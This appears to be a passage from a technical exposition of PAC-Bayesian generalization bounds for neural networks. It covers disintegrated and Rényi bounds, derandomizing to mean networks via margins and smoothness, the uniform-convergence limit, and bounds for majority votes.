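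$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\,e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w)\|R(w))}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w)\|R(w))}\right] \le 2\sqrt n.$$

By Markov's inequality, the quantity in the first bracket is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the bound.

The ordinary bound holds, for most samples, for every Q at once, whereas the disintegrated bound holds for most pairs of a sample and a network. The probability of a pair is defined only once a rule assigns a Q to each sample, so the training procedure has to be fixed before the draw. If someone could choose Q after seeing the network, they could train a network in the usual way and declare that Q equals P. The logarithm of the density ratio would be zero, and the certificate would barely exceed the training error, even for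 a network that had memorized its data. This violation would not show up in the formula, because only the requirement that w be drawn from Q rules it out.

The procedure may still include a lot of tuning. If a user tries a thousand learning rates on the bound set and settles on one Q before drawing a network from it, the whole search counts as the procedure. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2023), in *A general framework for the practical disintegration of PAC-Bayesian bounds*, fix the randomness of stochastic gradient descent so that training is a deterministic function of the sample and the prior.

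One can recover a statement about all Q by applying Markov's inequality first to the sample and then, separately, to the draw. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for every Q, at most a fraction δ′ of its draws violate the bound with δδ′ in place of δ. Setting both δ and δ′ to 0.025 keeps the total chance of failure at 5 percent and adds 4.4 nats to the penalty. In the running example, this raises the certificate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

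The approach also applies to risk measures other than average loss and to predictors other than single networks. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues prove disintegrated bounds for risk measures that can account for imbalances between subgroups in the data. Bastian and colleagues apply the approach to majority votes by drawing one set of voting weights from a distribution.

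### What the draw costs for Gaussians

The penalty now depends on luck, but for Gaussians of equal width it doesn't depend on it much. Let P have mean v and Q have mean m, both with standard deviation σ in every weight. The drawn weights are w = m + ε, where ε is the Gaussian noise. Writing out the two densities gives

$$\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} = \frac{\|m-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(m-v)\cdot\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

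The first term is the KL divergence. The second has mean zero and standard deviation ‖m − v‖/σ, which equals √(2KL). Only the noise along the line from v to m affects the second term, so the standard deviation does not depend on the number of weights for a given KL divergence.

With a divergence of 2,000 nats, the penalty therefore has a mean of 2,000 nats and a standard deviation of 63. About one draw in 44 has a penalty at least two standard deviations above the mean, or 2,126 nats. At that penalty, a network with 2 percent error on the bound set gets a certificate of 9.0 percent, compared with 8.7 percent at the mean. At two standard deviations below the mean, the certificate is 8.4 percent.

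If Q's standard deviation is t times P's, with t below 1, the penalty fluctuates further, by about (1 − t²)√(d/2) nats for d weights. For a million weights and t = 0.9, this is 134 nats, which is small compared with the 10,361 nats that the narrowing adds to the average penalty.

Certifying the single network also takes less computation. One pass over the bound set gives its exact empirical risk, so the user doesn't need to draw repeatedly from the distribution or correct for sampling error.

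The deployed network contains the noise ε. Judging by the earlier comparison with mean networks, this noise lowers accuracy a lot when the prior is centered on random weights and hardly at all when the prior is trained.

### How to lose the guarantee

If a developer draws a network, dislikes its error on the bound set and draws again, the theorem no longer covers the procedure. A union bound fixes this. To cover the best of k draws, the developer applies the bound to each draw with δ/k in place of δ, which adds ln k to the penalty. Choosing the best of 100 draws adds 4.6 nats, which raises the bound by about a hundredth of a percentage point in the running example, so it is reasonable as long as the developer counts the draws. A developer who doesn't want to set a limit in advance can give the j-th draw a share δ/(j(j+1)) of the failure probability. These shares add up to δ, and the penalty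 for the hundredth draw then increases by 9.2 nats.

Nobody can tell from the final network how many others the developer drew and discarded. The developer can make the draw verifiable by committing to a random seed before computing Q, so that an auditor can repeat the draw and get the same weights.

Evaluating the formula at the mean of Q is a more subtle error because the result looks plausible. At w = m the noise is zero, and for Gaussians of equal width the logarithm of the density ratio equals the KL divergence. If the mean network has 1 percent error on the bound set, the formula gives 6.8 percent in the running example, which is lower than a typical draw would get. But the mean was not drawn from Q, and the theorem allows a set of weights with total probability δ to violate the bound. The mean has probability zero, so it could belong to that set. It is also far from the networks that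 the theorem is mostly about, since with a million weights a typical draw lies about 1,000σ from the mean.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) draws the same distinction. Whether a disintegrated guarantee holds depends on chance in both the draw of the network and the training sample. A guarantee for the mean network involves no draw but needs an additional penalty term.

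The certificate also does not apply if the developer changes the network after drawing it, for example by fine-tuning or pruning it, because the result is a different network.

### A penalty that ignores the draw

Viallard and colleagues remove luck from the penalty by replacing the density ratio at w with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that gives more weight to places where Q is much denser than P. For an order α > 1 it is

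$$D_\alpha(Q\|P) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

and it approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. For α fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r(w)\,\|\,R(w)\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\left[D_\alpha(Q\|P) + \frac{2\alpha-1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + \ln(2\sqrt n)\right].$$

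Under the Rényi bound, every network drawn from Q has the same penalty, and only its empirical risk varies. For Gaussians of equal width, the Rényi divergence is α times the KL divergence. Viallard and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments. In the running example, this value doubles the divergence from 2,000 nats to 4,000 and gives a certificate of 13.1 percent. Under the density-ratio bound, a draw would have a penalty that large only if its log density ratio were 32 standard deviations above the mean. Most of the gap between the two bounds comes from the choice of α. At α = 1.04, the Rényi bound gives 9.1 percent, about the same as the density-ratio bound gives for a draw two or three standard deviations above the mean.

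In the experiments, however, the Rényi bound usually gave better certificates. In the early version of the paper, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) used half of the training data to train priors and the other half, the bound set, to train Q and compute the bound. They treated the network after each pass through the prior data as the center of a candidate prior, and picked the candidate that did best on the bound set. The list of candidates is finite and does not depend on the bound set, so a union bound covers the choice.

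They then trained Q by minimizing each bound in turn and drew 400 networks from the result. The table gives average certificates, in percent, for a noise variance of 0.00001. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing.

| Dataset | Learning rate for Q | Density-ratio bound | Rényi bound | Randomized predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 25.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 68.8 | 30.2 | 36.8 |
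| MNIST | 0.000001 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.000001 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 16.1 |

The Rényi bound had the lowest average certificate in 20 of 24 settings, which spanned three datasets, two learning rates and four noise levels. The comparison included the older bounds of Catoni and of Blanchard and Fleuret.

These results reflect how well each bound works as a training objective more than how tight it is for a given Q. In the first row, minimizing the density-ratio bound let the penalty grow to about 7,600 nats. The gradient of that penalty with respect to the mean of Q contains the sampled noise, with a standard deviation of 1/(nσ) per weight, so a small σ makes training erratic. Viallard and colleagues identify this as the reason the mean of Q drifts away from the prior. The Rényi penalty has no such noise. On CIFAR-10, training with it left a Rényi divergence of only about 3 nats,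 so Q had hardly moved from the prior and the certificate mostly measures how good the prior was.

The gradient of the density-ratio penalty, averaged over the noise, equals the gradient of the KL divergence, which can be computed without sampling. A user can train on the KL divergence and then certify one draw with the density-ratio bound, which avoids both the unstable gradients and the doubled penalty. The theorem permits this because it allows any training procedure. A user who computes both certificates and reports the lower one must compute each with δ/2 in place of δ.

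The last column is higher than the Rényi column even though the KL divergence is half the Rényi divergence. This is because Viallard and colleagues estimated the randomized predictor's empirical risk from only 400 draws, and the correction for so few draws is large. The comparison shows that certifying one network takes less computation, but it doesn't show that randomized predictors inherently have worse certificates.

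The 400 draws also roughly agree with the theory, which predicts a standard deviation of √(2 × 7,600) ≈ 123 nats for the density-ratio penalty in the first row's setting. The observed value was about 120. The networks were almost equally good. On CIFAR-10, in the second row's setting, their test risk was about 28.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. The case that Markov's inequality cannot exclude, in which a tenth of Q's probability is on terrible networks, did not occur here.

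### When random initialization is the draw

Ordinary training already involves a random draw, because it starts from random weights. Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, use that draw instead of adding noise after training. The prior P is the distribution of the initial weights. For a fixed training sample, gradient descent maps each set of initial weights to a set of final weights, and Q is the resulting distribution of final weights. The trained network is a draw from Q, so the disintegrated bound applies to it with no loss of accuracy from added noise.

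The difficulty is that nobody writes down this Q, and the bound needs its density at the trained weights. Clerico and colleagues obtain that density by following the training path. Let C be the training objective, w₀ the initial weights and w_T the weights after training for a time T. For gradient descent in continuous time,

$$\ln\frac{q(w_T)}{p(w_T)} = \ln\frac{p(w_0)}{p(w_T)} + \int_0^T \Delta C(w_t)\,dt.$$

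The first term compares how likely the initial and trained weights are under the initial distribution. If this distribution is a Gaussian centered at zero with standard deviation σ, the term equals (‖w_T‖² − ‖w₀‖²)/(2σ²), so it increases when training makes the weights larger. Clerico and colleagues show that, for wide networks trained with suitably small steps, the term grows in proportion to the width, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

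In the second term, ΔC is the sum of the curvatures of the objective over all directions in weight space. Where the objective curves upward, gradient descent pulls neighboring paths together, which increases the density of Q around the path. With discrete steps of size η, a direction with curvature λ adds ln(1/(1 − ηλ)) nats at every step. If ηλ is 0.1, that is 0.105 nats, so 20 such directions add about 2,100 nats over 1,000 steps, more than the whole divergence in the running example. Flat regions add little. Clerico and colleagues cite studies that found only a few directions have large curvature late in training, but a network with millions of weights can accumulate a large penalty from many slight curvatures.

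Longer training makes this worse. The distribution of end points contracts toward isolated local minima, and the penalty grows without limit, for the same reason that it is infinite when Q is concentrated on a single weight vector. The stopping time must also be chosen before training, because it cannot depend on the sample or the initial weights. A developer choosing among K checkpoints can list them in advance and add ln K, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 checkpoints. Choosing the best of several random seeds needs the same correction as choosing among several draws.

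The theorem for discrete steps also requires that, with high probability over samples and initial weights, the objective is twice differentiable along the path and its curvature stays below 1/(2η). A single training run cannot confirm that these conditions hold with high probability.

Clerico and colleagues extend the result to stochastic gradient descent and to momentum, where each step retains a fraction μ of the previous one. With momentum, each step shrinks the volume of the joint space of weights and velocities by a factor of μ per weight, so with μ = 0.9 and a million weights, each step adds about 105,000 nats. (This term has a minus sign in the paper, which looks like a mistake, since the paper's general theorem gives a plus.) With 50,000 examples, the bound is useless within a few steps.

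For plain gradient descent, the bound is computable in principle, but computing it requires curvature information from every step of training. Clerico and colleagues report no certificates for trained networks and leave efficient computation and tests of the bound's tightness to future work.

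## Deploying the network at the centre of the distribution

In the tests described earlier, the mean network made about as many errors as the randomized predictor, or fewer, but the ordinary certificate does not bound the mean network's risk.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and is right on every input when |w| exceeds 0.01 and wrong on every input otherwise. Let P and Q both be the normal distribution N(0,1). The randomized predictor draws w from Q, so it is wrong only when w is within 0.01 of zero, which happens 0.8 percent of the time. The divergence between Q and P is zero, so with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the certificate is about 1.2 percent. But the mean network has weight zero, so it is always wrong. Q has a single peak, located at the mean, so this failure can occur even when Q is not split into separate clusters.

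Measuring the mean network's training error would reveal this, but a small change to the example hides the problem. A computer stores inputs with finite precision, so there are only countably many possible training samples. We can therefore give each sample its own weight value close to zero, and suppose that the network with exactly that weight is right on that sample and wrong everywhere else. At all other weights, the network is always right. After seeing the sample, we center Q on its value. The special values have total probability zero, so the randomized predictor never errs, and the divergence is tiny because Q's center is close to zero. The mean network has no training errors but fails on every input outside the sample.

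A guarantee for the mean network needs an assumption about how the network's outputs change when its weights change. Researchers have used assumptions based on margins, noise resilience and smoothness.

### Margins

The margin of a network on an example is the score it gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. A positive margin means a right answer. Suppose that on any given input, random noise in the weights changes the margin by more than γ/2 with probability at most ε. If the mean network gets an input wrong, most of its noisy copies then have a margin of at most γ/2 on that input. Conversely, where most noisy copies have a margin of at most γ/2, the mean network's margin is at most γ. Let L_γ be the share of new inputs on which the margin is at most γ, let L̂_γ be the same share on the training data, and let w̄ be the mean of Q. Then

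$$R(\bar w) \le L_{\gamma/2}(Q) + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat L_{\gamma/2}(Q) \le \hat L_{\gamma}(\bar w) + \varepsilon.$$

A PAC-Bayes bound on the margin loss at γ/2 connects the two inequalities. Q appears only in the proof, so nobody has to sample from it. The drawback is that the resulting bound uses the share of training examples on which the mean network's margin is at most γ, which is larger than its training error.

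Langford and Shawe-Taylor used this idea for linear classifiers in 2002, and Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, turned it into a general recipe. The linear case shows how well it can work. Scale the inputs and the classifier's weight vector to length at most 1. Multiplying the weights by a constant changes no answers, so one can enlarge them by a factor θ/γ before adding standard normal noise to each weight. The noise shifts the output on any one input by a normal amount with standard deviation at most 1, while the margin to be preserved has grown from γ to θ. The chance of a shift larger than θ/2 is at most exp(−θ²/8), which equals 1/n if θ² = 8 ln n. With a standard normal prior, the divergence is at most

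$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\theta^2}{2\gamma^2} = \frac{4\ln n}{\gamma^2}.$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With 50,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, the divergence is 4,328 nats. If 2 percent of the training examples fall short of that margin, the bound limits the error rate of the fixed classifier to 13.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. The bound needs no trained prior, and the user can choose γ after seeing the data.

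This works because the noise only has to be harmless on each input with high probability. Biggs and Guedj prove that if it had to be harmless with certainty, the divergence for some linear classifiers would grow at least in proportion to the number of weights. Independent noise of size σ in each of d weights moves the output by about σ on a typical input of length 1. On an input of the same length aligned with the noise, it moves the output by about σ√d, which is 1,000σ for a million weights.

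The best-known margin bound for deep networks has the stricter requirement. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, look for a noise level at which, at least half the time, the noise moves no output by γ/4 or more on any allowed input. They discard the part of Q that violates this and obtain

$$R(\bar w) \le \hat L_\gamma(\bar w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

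In the running example, the square-root term alone is 80 percentage points, compared with a certificate of 8.7 percent for the randomized predictor.

Deep networks usually have a much larger divergence than that, because later layers can amplify the noise in earlier ones. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the proof assumes that every layer stretches the noise by this factor. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the product of the spectral norms as the network's global Lipschitz constant, a limit on how sensitive the output is to the input. In a network with ten layers of spectral norm 2, the product is 1,024. The tolerable noise is then roughly 1,024 times smaller than with layers of norm 1, and the divergence is about a million times larger because it depends on the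 inverse square of the noise.

This bound can be computed from the weights and the training data, under the mild assumptions that inputs have limited length and the network has a standard feedforward architecture. Its weakness is that it is large. Biggs and Guedj simplify the proof by requiring only that the noise be harmless with high probability, and they replace a factor equal to the number of layers with √(ln n). Their bound still contains the product of spectral norms, and they acknowledge that for deep networks it shares the shortcomings of the earlier one.

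In 2020, Banerjee, Chen and Zhou instead assumed limits on the network's first and second derivatives across weight values. Biggs and Guedj call this a strong assumption and note that the resulting bound cannot be evaluated as stated. The bound also contains a term for the chance that noise changes the margin substantially, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that this term does not shrink as the sample grows.

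### Noise resilience on the training data

The product of spectral norms describes a worst case, in which each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Trained networks rarely behave like this on real inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, therefore use the training inputs to measure how the network responds to noise in its weights.

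They call a network noise-resilient at an input if at most a fraction 1/√n of the noise draws change the margin there by more than γ/2. Different draws may do harm at different inputs. Let μ̂ be the share of training inputs at which the network is not resilient, and μ the corresponding share of new inputs. Up to a term of order 1/√n, their general theorem gives

$$R(\bar w) \le \hat L_\gamma(\bar w) + \hat\mu + \mu + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

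The difficulty is that μ is unknown, and assuming it is small would presuppose much of what the bound is supposed to prove, namely that the network behaves on new data as it does on the training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter limit μ one layer at a time. They list conditions that together make a network resilient to weight noise at an input, such as limits on the size of each layer's output and on how strongly each layer responds to the layers below it. They order the conditions so that each one is stable under the noise wherever the earlier ones hold. The first condition is stable at every input, so a PAC-Bayes bound applies to it as it does to a correct prediction. If the condition holds on all training inputs, it holds on most new inputs. The next condition is stable on those inputs, so the same argument carries it over to new data. The last step applies the argument to the margin. Each condition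 adds another bound to the total, so the penalty has a factor proportional to depth, but it no longer contains the product of spectral norms.

One of the conditions is unrealistic. If the input to a ReLU unit is close to zero, a little noise can flip the unit on or off. The proof excludes these flips by requiring that no unit has an input close to zero on any training example. The penalty is inversely proportional to the smallest input magnitude across all units and training examples, and in real networks some of these magnitudes are tiny.

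The experiments used MNIST networks with 40 units per layer. Apart from the problematic condition, the quantities that replace the spectral norms were mostly between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D like 1.57^D. The earlier bound's spectral-norm term reached 1,000 to 100,000 and grew like 2.15^D. At 28 layers, this difference in growth amounts to a factor of about 6,600. Because of the near-zero inputs, however, the new bound was orders of magnitude larger than the older ones at moderate depth and became smaller than them only at around 28 layers. Leaving out the 5 percent of training examples with the smallest values would have reduced the worst term by orders of magnitude, to about 10,000, but the theorem does not allow this.

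All the quantities in the penalty can be computed on the training data, but none of the resulting bounds comes near a usable error rate. Nagarajan and Kolter regard the condition on ReLU inputs as a limitation of their analysis rather than of the general method, and suggest allowing a small share of the units to flip.

### The Jensen gap

Lemire Paquin and colleagues avoid margins and start from an identity that holds for any loss:

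$$R(\bar w) = \hat r(\bar w) + \big[R(Q) - \hat r(Q)\big] + \Omega,$$

$$\Omega = \big[R(\bar w) - R(Q)\big] - \big[\hat r(\bar w) - \hat r(Q)\big].$$

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits R(Q) − r̂(Q). The remaining term, Ω, is exactly how much the difference between true and training loss changes when the mean network replaces the randomized predictor. The Jensen gap is the loss at the average weights minus the average loss, and Ω is its value on new data minus its value on the training data.

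In the original single-weight example, the mean network errs 99.2 percentage points more often than the randomized predictor on both training and new data, so Ω is about zero. The mean network's failure is visible in its training error, which is 100 percent. In the version with memorized samples, the Jensen gap is zero on the training data and close to 100 percentage points on new data, so Ω is close to 100 points.

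The losses of neural networks are not convex in the weights. If they were, the mean network's risk could not exceed R(Q), and the certificate would also hold for the mean network. For a Gaussian Q with a small standard deviation σ, the Jensen gap is approximately −σ²/2 times the total curvature of the loss at w̄. Ω is then small if the loss has about the same total curvature at w̄ on new data as on the training data.

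To limit Ω, Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume that the loss changes by at most ℓ per unit change in the network's scores and that its gradient changes by at most β. With probability at least 1 − δ, every mean network whose weight vector has length at most ρ then satisfies

$$\Omega \le 2c\,\frac{\rho\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\beta^2 J + \ell^2 H} + 8\sigma^2 B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

J is built from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, so it measures how sensitive the scores are to small weight changes. H is built from the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, and measures how much that sensitivity varies at nearby weights. Both are averages over the training examples. The quantity σ²B bounds the size of the Jensen gap on any input, and c is a constant that can be set to √π.

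Both terms vanish as the sample grows, and a smaller σ also reduces them. But a smaller σ increases the divergence from a prior of the same width, so the user has to choose a σ that keeps the total small.

The assumptions exclude many networks used in practice, including ReLU networks, because the scores must be twice differentiable in the weights. The 0-1 loss isn't smooth, so the bound has to use a smooth loss that is never below it. The loss used for ten-class MNIST networks can take values up to 18, and an average of 1 or more places no useful limit on the error rate. J and H also involve the largest values over all weight vectors of length up to ρ, which nobody can search exhaustively. Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the largest values seen during training and estimated the averages over noise by sampling, and they note that the results are not certified limits. Their general formula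 for B again contains products of spectral norms.

For linear classifiers, the new bound compares well with a standard bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. In a calculation with 100,000 training examples, the new bound was tighter for moderate weight sizes and about equal for large ones. On MNIST, its sharpest version was tighter over the whole range tested.

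The comparison for neural networks used a design from Biggs and Guedj with one hidden layer and the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, as its activation. With MNIST's actual 60,000 training examples, both the margin bound for this design and the smoothness bound gave the trivial limit of 1. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore evaluated the formulas as if there were 6 billion examples when they varied the batch size, and 100 billion when they varied the width. The table converts their fitted growth rates into the percentage change when the width or the batch size doubles, at two learning rates.

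| Quantity | Width doubled, rate 0.01 | Width doubled, rate 0.05 | Batch doubled, rate 0.01 | Batch doubled, rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin bound | +69 | +37 | −9 | −15 |
| Smoothness bound | +21 | +30 | +6 | −10 |
| Test error | −3 | −7 | −2 | −2 |

The smoothness bound grows more slowly with width, but both bounds grow even though wider networks had slightly lower test errors. The theory has been more useful for training than for certification. Adding a simplified penalty on J and H to the training objective raised an eight-layer network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 78.8 to 81.5 percent at a batch size of 4,096.

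### The uniform-convergence limit

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that in some cases better analysis cannot bring these numbers down. They had noticed that existing bounds can get worse with more data. For five-layer MNIST networks trained one example at a time, doubling the training set cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by about 60 percent, because the weights moved further from their starting values. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

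Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that training error and true error be close for every network in some set at the same time. A smaller set allows a tighter bound. They consider the smallest set that could still work, the networks that the training algorithm produces from typical samples, and construct a learning task in which even the bound for this set is useless.

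Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label, and D Gaussian noise coordinates, which carry no information about the label. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step on n examples. Its output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the classification is right. The signal coordinates contribute 4 to this product on every input. On a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32 more, because the gradient step added that example's noise to the weights. On a new input, their contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000.

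If we reverse the sign of the noise coordinates in every training example and keep the labels, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. This flipped sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform-convergence bound with δ = 0.05 may fail on 5 percent of samples, but they must be the same samples for every classifier. For at least 90 percent of samples, the bound must therefore hold on both the sample and its flipped version. So for most trained classifiers, it must hold on a sample where the classifier's error is 100 percent, while its true error is almost zero. The bound must then be almost 100 percentage points, although the actual difference between training and test error is negligible.

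A sample that makes a classifier look worse than it is matters even though a PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on risk, because the bound restricts the difference between empirical and true risk in both directions. The divergence KL(Q||P) also does not depend on which sample the classifier is tested on. If the noise in Q is small enough to preserve the mean classifier's answers, as margin arguments require, then Q also errs on the whole flipped sample. With a true risk of 0.01 percent, the coin divergence between the 100 percent error rate on that sample and the true risk is 9.2 nats, so the Seeger-Maurer bound can hold on the flipped sample only if KL(Q||P) is at least about 9.2n. The certificate on the original sample is then above 99.9 percent, even with no training errors.

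A wider Q might not make these errors, but it would then differ from the mean classifier on the flipped sample, and some derandomization methods add that difference to the bound. For these methods, Nagarajan and Kolter prove the weaker result that the bound is at least about 22 percentage points when the true error is negligible. The smoothness bound came later, but the same argument should apply to it because its ingredients also control differences in both directions.

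The problem also appears in a trained neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these new points, even though they follow the same distribution as the training data. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a simple overall boundary with small irregularities around the training points. These irregularities hardly affect the test error but make uniform convergence fail.

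The result concerns only particular examples trained without explicit regularization, and Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes, for instance, weight decay. It assumes one prior for all samples, so it does not rule out good bounds with a prior trained on separate data. It also does not apply to disintegrated bounds, which cover a network only together with the sample that produced it. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) presents the result as a reason to look beyond uniform convergence and turns to estimating test error from unlabeled data.

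### Comparing the network with a surrogate

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replies that uniform convergence can still explain why such a predictor works if it is applied to a surrogate predictor instead. The surrogate may have a higher training error than the learned predictor, but it comes from a class where training error and risk are uniformly close. The learned predictor's risk is then at most the surrogate's training error, plus the surrogate's generalization gap, plus any amount by which the learned predictor's risk exceeds the surrogate's.

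In the linear example, one surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. It makes no errors, and it has so few parameters that a standard bound for it is tight. Another surrogate keeps the signal weights and replaces the noise weights with a fresh random draw from the distribution that training gives them. Its weights have the same distribution as the learned classifier's, so the two have the same risk on average over samples. Since this surrogate has not memorized the training examples, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Negrea and colleagues recommend this kind of surrogate, which replaces the learned predictor with its conditional distribution given part of the information in the sample.

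The reply is consistent with the theorem, because the lower limit of 22 points applies to the largest difference between the classifier and Q over all samples the bound has to cover, including the flipped one. On the sample that produced the classifier, the classifier and a well-chosen surrogate can agree completely.

The surrogate argument explains why the classifier generalizes, but it does not by itself give a certificate. Building either surrogate in the example requires knowing which coordinates are noise, and comparing the risks requires knowing how that noise is distributed. Someone certifying a mean network from a sample alone knows neither.

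## Deploying an average or a vote

A developer can average the weights of the networks in Q, which gives the mean network, or run many of the networks on the same input and combine their predictions. In the earlier single-weight example, the mean network is always wrong, but 99.2 percent of the networks drawn from Q are right on every input, so a majority vote over Q is always right.

An average or a vote is a fixed predictor, since it always gives the same answer for the same input. How much of the certificate applies to it depends on the loss.

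### Averaged probabilities and the log loss

Most classification networks output a probability for each class. Let p_w(y|x) be the probability that the network with weights w gives to the correct class y on input x. The averaged predictor outputs the average of these probabilities under Q. Because the negative logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[p_w(y|x)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[-\ln p_w(y|x)\big].$$

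The left side is the log loss of the averaged predictor on one example, and the right side is the expected log loss of the randomized predictor. The inequality holds on every example, so it also holds on average over new data. A certificate for the randomized predictor's log loss is therefore valid for the averaged predictor, with no extra term. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average loss is 1.20 nats, but the loss of the averaged probability is 0.69 nats. The same argument applies to any loss that is convex in the output, such as squared error. The loss need not be convex in the weights, because the averaging happens after each network has computed its output.

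Jensen's inequality does not apply directly to the bounded log loss. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues put a floor of 0.00001 under the probabilities, which makes the loss flat below the floor and therefore not convex. If half the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.00002 and the other half give it zero, averaging their probabilities produces a loss 0.35 nats higher than their average loss. With ten classes, multiplying each network's probabilities by 0.9999 and adding 0.00001 to each avoids the problem. The probabilities still sum to 1 and none falls below the floor, so Jensen's inequality applies.

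A log-loss certificate bounds the error rate only loosely unless the certificate is very low. When the averaged predictor's top class is wrong, the correct class has probability at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69 nats. By Markov's inequality, the error rate is at most the expected loss divided by 0.69. Certifying an error rate below 10 percent this way requires a log-loss certificate below 0.07 nats. The MNIST certificate of 2.3 nats mentioned earlier gives a limit of over 300 percent.

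### Why a vote can double the error

The majority vote returns the class with the largest total weight under Q. For a given example, let V be the share of Q that gives a wrong answer. The average of V over new data is R(Q). If the vote is wrong, V is at least one half, so Markov's inequality gives

$$R(\text{vote}) \le \Pr\big(V \ge \tfrac12\big) \le 2\,R(Q).$$

In the running example, this raises the certificate from 8.7 percent to 17.4 percent. The factor of two cannot be improved without more information. Suppose slightly more than half of the networks give the same wrong answer on 17.4 percent of inputs, and no network errs on the rest. The randomized predictor then errs about 8.7 percent of the time, and the vote errs 17.4 percent of the time. If slightly less than half of the networks erred on those inputs, R(Q) would be almost the same, but the vote would never err.

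In practice, votes rarely come close to the worst case. In the results from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues shown earlier, the vote of 100 networks never made more errors than the randomized predictor.

A vote of 100 networks drawn from Q is a different classifier from the vote of all of Q. The ordinary bound does not cover it, because a uniform distribution over 100 weight vectors has infinite divergence from a continuous prior. To bound the average risk of m independently drawn networks, one can adapt the proof of the disintegrated bound by averaging its central quantity over the m draws before applying Markov's inequality. The penalty is then the average of the networks' log density ratios. In the running example, the bound on the average risk is again about 8.7 percent, so the risk of the m networks' vote is at most twice that, or about 17.4 percent.

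### Using the overlap between errors

The factor-two bound ignores whether the networks err on the same inputs. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, account for this with the tandem loss T, the probability that two networks drawn independently from Q both err on a new example. For a given example that probability is V², so T is the average of V². Applying Markov's inequality to V² instead of V gives the second-order bound,

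$$R(\text{vote}) \le 4\,T.$$

This is tighter than the factor-two bound when T is less than half of R(Q). With two classes, T equals R(Q) minus half the rate at which two networks disagree, so this happens when networks disagree more often than they err.

Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues had already used the same information in 2006 in the C-bound. It rests on the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality, which uses both the mean and the variance of V. In the notation used here, for R(Q) below one half,

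$$R(\text{vote}) \le \frac{T - R(Q)^2}{T - R(Q) + \frac14}.$$

The numerator is the variance of V. The C-bound is never looser than the second-order bound, and both become tighter than the factor-two bound when T falls below half of R(Q). The table compares the three bounds for a Q with a known risk of 8.7 percent. All figures are percentages.

| How the networks err | Tandem loss | Factor two | Second-order | C-bound | Vote's actual risk |
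|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same inputs | 8.7 | 17.4 | 34.8 | 31.8 | 8.7 |
| Just over half of them on the same 17.4% of inputs | 4.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Independently of each other | 0.8 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

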